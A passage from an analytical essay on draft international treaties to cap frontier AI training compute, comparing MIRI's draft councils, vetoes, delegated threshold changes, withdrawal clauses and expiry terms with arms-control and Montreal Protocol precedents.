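Other states could join the council, but each new member would bring another veto. The remaining parties can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they can't adopt anything. An amendment takes effect for every party once the council agrees to it.

The Director-General has one independent power. If waiting would create a security risk, he or she can immediately change a compute threshold, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

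Suppose the technical body discovers a training method that needs only a third of the usual compute. The Director-General lowers the ban's threshold from 10^24 operations to 3.3 × 10^23. China approves the change, but the United States doesn't. The threshold returns to 10^24 on day 31, although developers may know about the method by then. A real treaty would have to settle two questions that the draft's articles on institutions and training leave open: whether the Director-General could renew the measure every 30 days, and what a company should do with a run it began lawfully at 5 × 10^23.

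Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects their agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. This is true of proposals to raise the threshold, but an unchanged threshold also gets weaker as methods improve, and a government that wants the weaker rule can then veto a lower one. The case for a double veto therefore depends heavily on whether their ban on research slows this process as intended.

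The draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the parties. The council changes the thresholds by consensus or, if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours, by a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. Neither the United States nor China has a veto, and the ten elected members could outvote all five permanent ones.

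Changing the main text of the book's draft is far harder. A third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and every party must accept it. If the council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Oddly, one small state could block a change to the voting procedure, while six council members could cut the compute threshold to a tenth of its value for every party.

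The 15-member council could respond faster than a two-member council whose members disagree, and it would give states without frontier developers a real vote. But the two states whose companies the threshold mainly restricts are much less likely to join it.

### Accepting limits in advance

The main argument for delegation is speed. Scher and colleagues want a technical body that can decide rapidly because the field changes too fast for ordinary treaty procedures. Another argument is expertise. Specialists who see training records and test results would know better than ministers meeting every three years whether 10^24 operations had become dangerous.

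The objection is that a state would have to obey limits it never approved. A parliament might ratify a ban at 10^27, which affects a few companies, and find two years later that officials abroad had lowered it to 10^25. A version of this problem has already reached an American court. After the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty's parties made a decision on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that it couldn't enforce that decision as American law. The judges were concerned about letting an international body make law for the United States. The parties' decision was not an adjustment under Article 2(9), but the concern would apply at least as strongly to a technical body for AI.

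Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that governments are likely to change their assessment of AI's risks and benefits more quickly than they do in other fields. If an agreement leaves them too little freedom to respond, they become more likely to violate it. He expects governments to give up more of that freedom if they take the danger as seriously as leaders took nuclear war in the 1960s. So how much authority states will delegate depends largely on how seriously they take the danger when they sign.

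In discussing which chips should have built-in security devices, Aarne and Petrie doubt that a body could impose thresholds on the strongest states. No technical mechanism would stop a country that makes its own chips from producing powerful ones without the devices, so they expect governments to renegotiate these thresholds continuously. They would let the limit on cluster size rise if monitoring worked well and fall if it didn't.

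This makes a majority's power to outvote the United States or China look weaker in practice than on paper. States could still avoid a full negotiation for every change by delegating within limits they had approved. A treaty might set a ban at 10^26, let a technical body lower it by up to a factor of six a year, and require an amendment to go below 10^24. Each parliament would then know the strictest ban it was accepting. A temporary power like the Director-General's could cover sudden discoveries. Once methods improved beyond the permitted range, the parties would still have to agree on a change, but they would have had some years to prepare.

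### The right to leave

A state that can't block a new threshold can still withdraw from the treaty, if the treaty allows it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless all the parties consent or a right to withdraw was intended or implied. An unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside an AI agreement became able to build more advanced AI than its members.

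Most arms control treaties avoid the uncertainty with a clause that lets a state leave, after giving notice, if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The notice period is 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, three months in the New START nuclear treaty, six months in its predecessor START and a year in the Outer Space Treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under such a clause in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many governments don't recognise its withdrawal.

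The notice period determines how much protection a withdrawal clause gives an outvoted state. Under the Montreal Protocol, a party can withdraw with one year's notice after its first four years, but an adjustment normally takes effect six months after notification. An outvoted state that gave notice at once would still have to obey the new limit for about six months. That period would be longer under either MIRI draft, since an emergency change applies immediately and withdrawal takes 12 months.

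Finke recommends a four-month withdrawal period for an agreement that limits training compute. He imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outside country could realistically catch up, he wouldn't include a withdrawal clause.

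The departing country may itself be the threat. With a four-month notice period, a government could prepare in secret, announce its withdrawal and start a banned run before the others had worked out a response. MIRI's drafts, designed for this case, require a departing state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment during a 12-month notice period. After it leaves, other states may still use sabotage or military force if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

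On those terms, withdrawal protects a government's legal freedom but very little of its ability to develop AI. The burden would also fall unevenly. In the two-member version, the United States and China can veto any lasting change, so they would seldom need to withdraw over a new threshold. The other parties have no vote on the threshold and would lose their chips if they withdrew.

An expiry date gives governments another way out of the limit. Finke would end the agreement after five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government that wanted to escape the limit would only have to refuse an extension. MIRI's drafts have no end date, so the restrictions continue until the parties agree to relax them.

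Finke acknowledges that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to train larger models. They might buy chips, build data centres and collect training data, all of which could be legal under a treaty that limited only training runs. He suggests the parties might have to extend the restrictions to these preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce just as some members were getting ready to leave.
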